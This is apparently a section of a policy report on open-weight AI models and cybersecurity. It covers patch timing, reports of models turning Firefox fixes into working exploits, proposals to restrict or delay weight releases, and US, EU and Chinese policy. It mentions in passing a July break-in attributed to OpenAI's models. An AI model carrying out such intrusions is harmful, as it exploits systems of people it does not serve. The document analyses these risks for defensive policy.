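Suppose maintainers take 60 days to write and release a patch and users take 30 days to install it. If an equally capable open model arrives after 180 days, every flaw that defenders find in the first 90 days can be closed before then. If it arrives after 120 days, only flaws found in the first 30 days can be closed in time, and if it arrives after 90 days, none can. Defences against distillation that lengthened the lag from 120 days to 150 would therefore double the useful search time, from 30 days to 60.

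Faster patching helps just as much. Open-source projects often publish corrected code before the new version reaches users, which gives attackers time to study it. In October, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned security fixes for six Firefox releases into working attacks, for about $1,000 each, before users received the fixes. Anthropic found that Mythos Preview, a hosted model, could also build working attacks from 8 of 18 recent Firefox patches.

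Mozilla ordinarily keeps detailed Firefox bug reports private for several months after a fix because some users update slowly, according to its *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026). Keeping reports private helps less when a model can identify the flaw from the corrected code. Projects would gain more by shortening the time between publishing a fix and delivering it to users.

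A head start doesn't protect equipment that nobody updates, such as an old router or a hospital scanner whose manufacturer has closed. Defenders who can't get the hosted model benefit only from what others repair. The programmer jyn, who urges the industry to use the time it has left, considers installing the fixes the hardest part. Many other harms, such as faked photographs of real people, can't be patched. Restricting a model also has no benefit once people can download an equally capable one for free.

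Z.ai delayed the release of GLM-5.3's weights for only two weeks while selected security partners used the model under controlled conditions. Few projects can find many flaws, fix them and distribute the fixes in that time. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts the delay with the lasting restrictions at OpenAI and Anthropic. Z.ai also offered to scan open-source projects for flaws, which could help for longer than the delay did.

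### Restricting release or preparing for it

One response is to ban developers from publishing the weights of models above some level of danger. In The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*, Henry Papadatos of the non-profit SaferAI argues that the industry "shouldn't open-source dangerous capabilities", because hospitals can't change tactics in a week as ransomware gangs can.

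The alternative is to assume that capabilities will spread and to strengthen defences in the meantime. Clem Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, thinks systems that stop one attack can help stop millions more. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to investigate a July break-in by OpenAI's models, after safeguards on leading US models had blocked its requests for help. That case shows that defenders sometimes need a model that no provider can restrict, but it is much weaker evidence about how well a hospital with no security team could defend itself.

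The main difficulty with a threshold is binding the developers who publish the strongest models. A US rule would cover Meta and Nvidia but not Z.ai or Moonshot, so the lag between closed and open-weight models might barely change. An agreement between the US and China could change it, but each government would have to trust the other's tests.

A fixed waiting period would be less drastic than a ban. If developers had to wait 12 months before publishing the most dangerous models, and patches took 90 days to write and install, defenders would have about nine months to find flaws that could be fixed before release. Independent researchers and companies that need private copies would also have to wait, so the rule should apply only to models that fail a specific test. A waiting period would be too weak for an ability that defenders still couldn't counter after a year.

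Governments can prepare defences for a world where dangerous capabilities are common and also try to slow the spread of the worst ones. Pilz, Heim and Brown want them to do the first and consider the second.

### Open-weight policy in the US, the EU and China

The US government has no general restriction on publishing model weights. Its voluntary review of advanced models exempts open ones, although officials might include them later if their abilities increase sharply (Xinhua, *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型*, 2026). The White House's August list of 15 technologies critical to national security also omits open-weight AI (Stan, *The US critical tech list has crypto, not open-weight AI*, 2026).

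US policymakers have paid more attention to where models come from. In November officials were considering whether to make US companies disclose their use of Chinese models, such as Airbnb's use of Alibaba's Qwen for customer service. A House bill introduced in October would stop federal agencies from using or buying models from "foreign entities of concern", or software built on them. The Senate's draft defence bill would bar the Defense Department from using models by Z.ai, DeepSeek, Moonshot and others, including models distilled from theirs. Neither bill had become law when Zhou described them in mid-October.

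These measures might make US companies and agencies less dependent on Chinese suppliers, but they would not stop a criminal from downloading GLM-5.3. The rule on distilled models would also be hard to enforce, because a finished model doesn't come with a reliable record of whose answers its developer used.

The EU's AI Act exempts developers who publish a general-purpose model under a free and open licence from some documentation duties, though they still need a copyright policy and a public summary of their training data. If the model poses "systemic risk", they may still publish it, but they lose the exemption and must test the model, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents.

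The EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if training it took more than 10²⁵ calculations. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5 took about six times that many and Kimi K2.5 a little over half, though Kimi K2.5 scores nearly as high. The European Commission can also designate a model because of its abilities, and it will need to do so if developers keep training strong models with less computation than the threshold.

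China's government has encouraged open models. The State Council's "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 called for a thriving open-source ecosystem. But companies make their own commercial decisions, and these can change. Baidu started publishing weights after DeepSeek's success, while Epoch AI saw signs in April that Alibaba was moving towards closed releases. If the strongest Chinese developers stopped publishing weights, open-weight models could quickly fall further behind closed ones, even without a new law.
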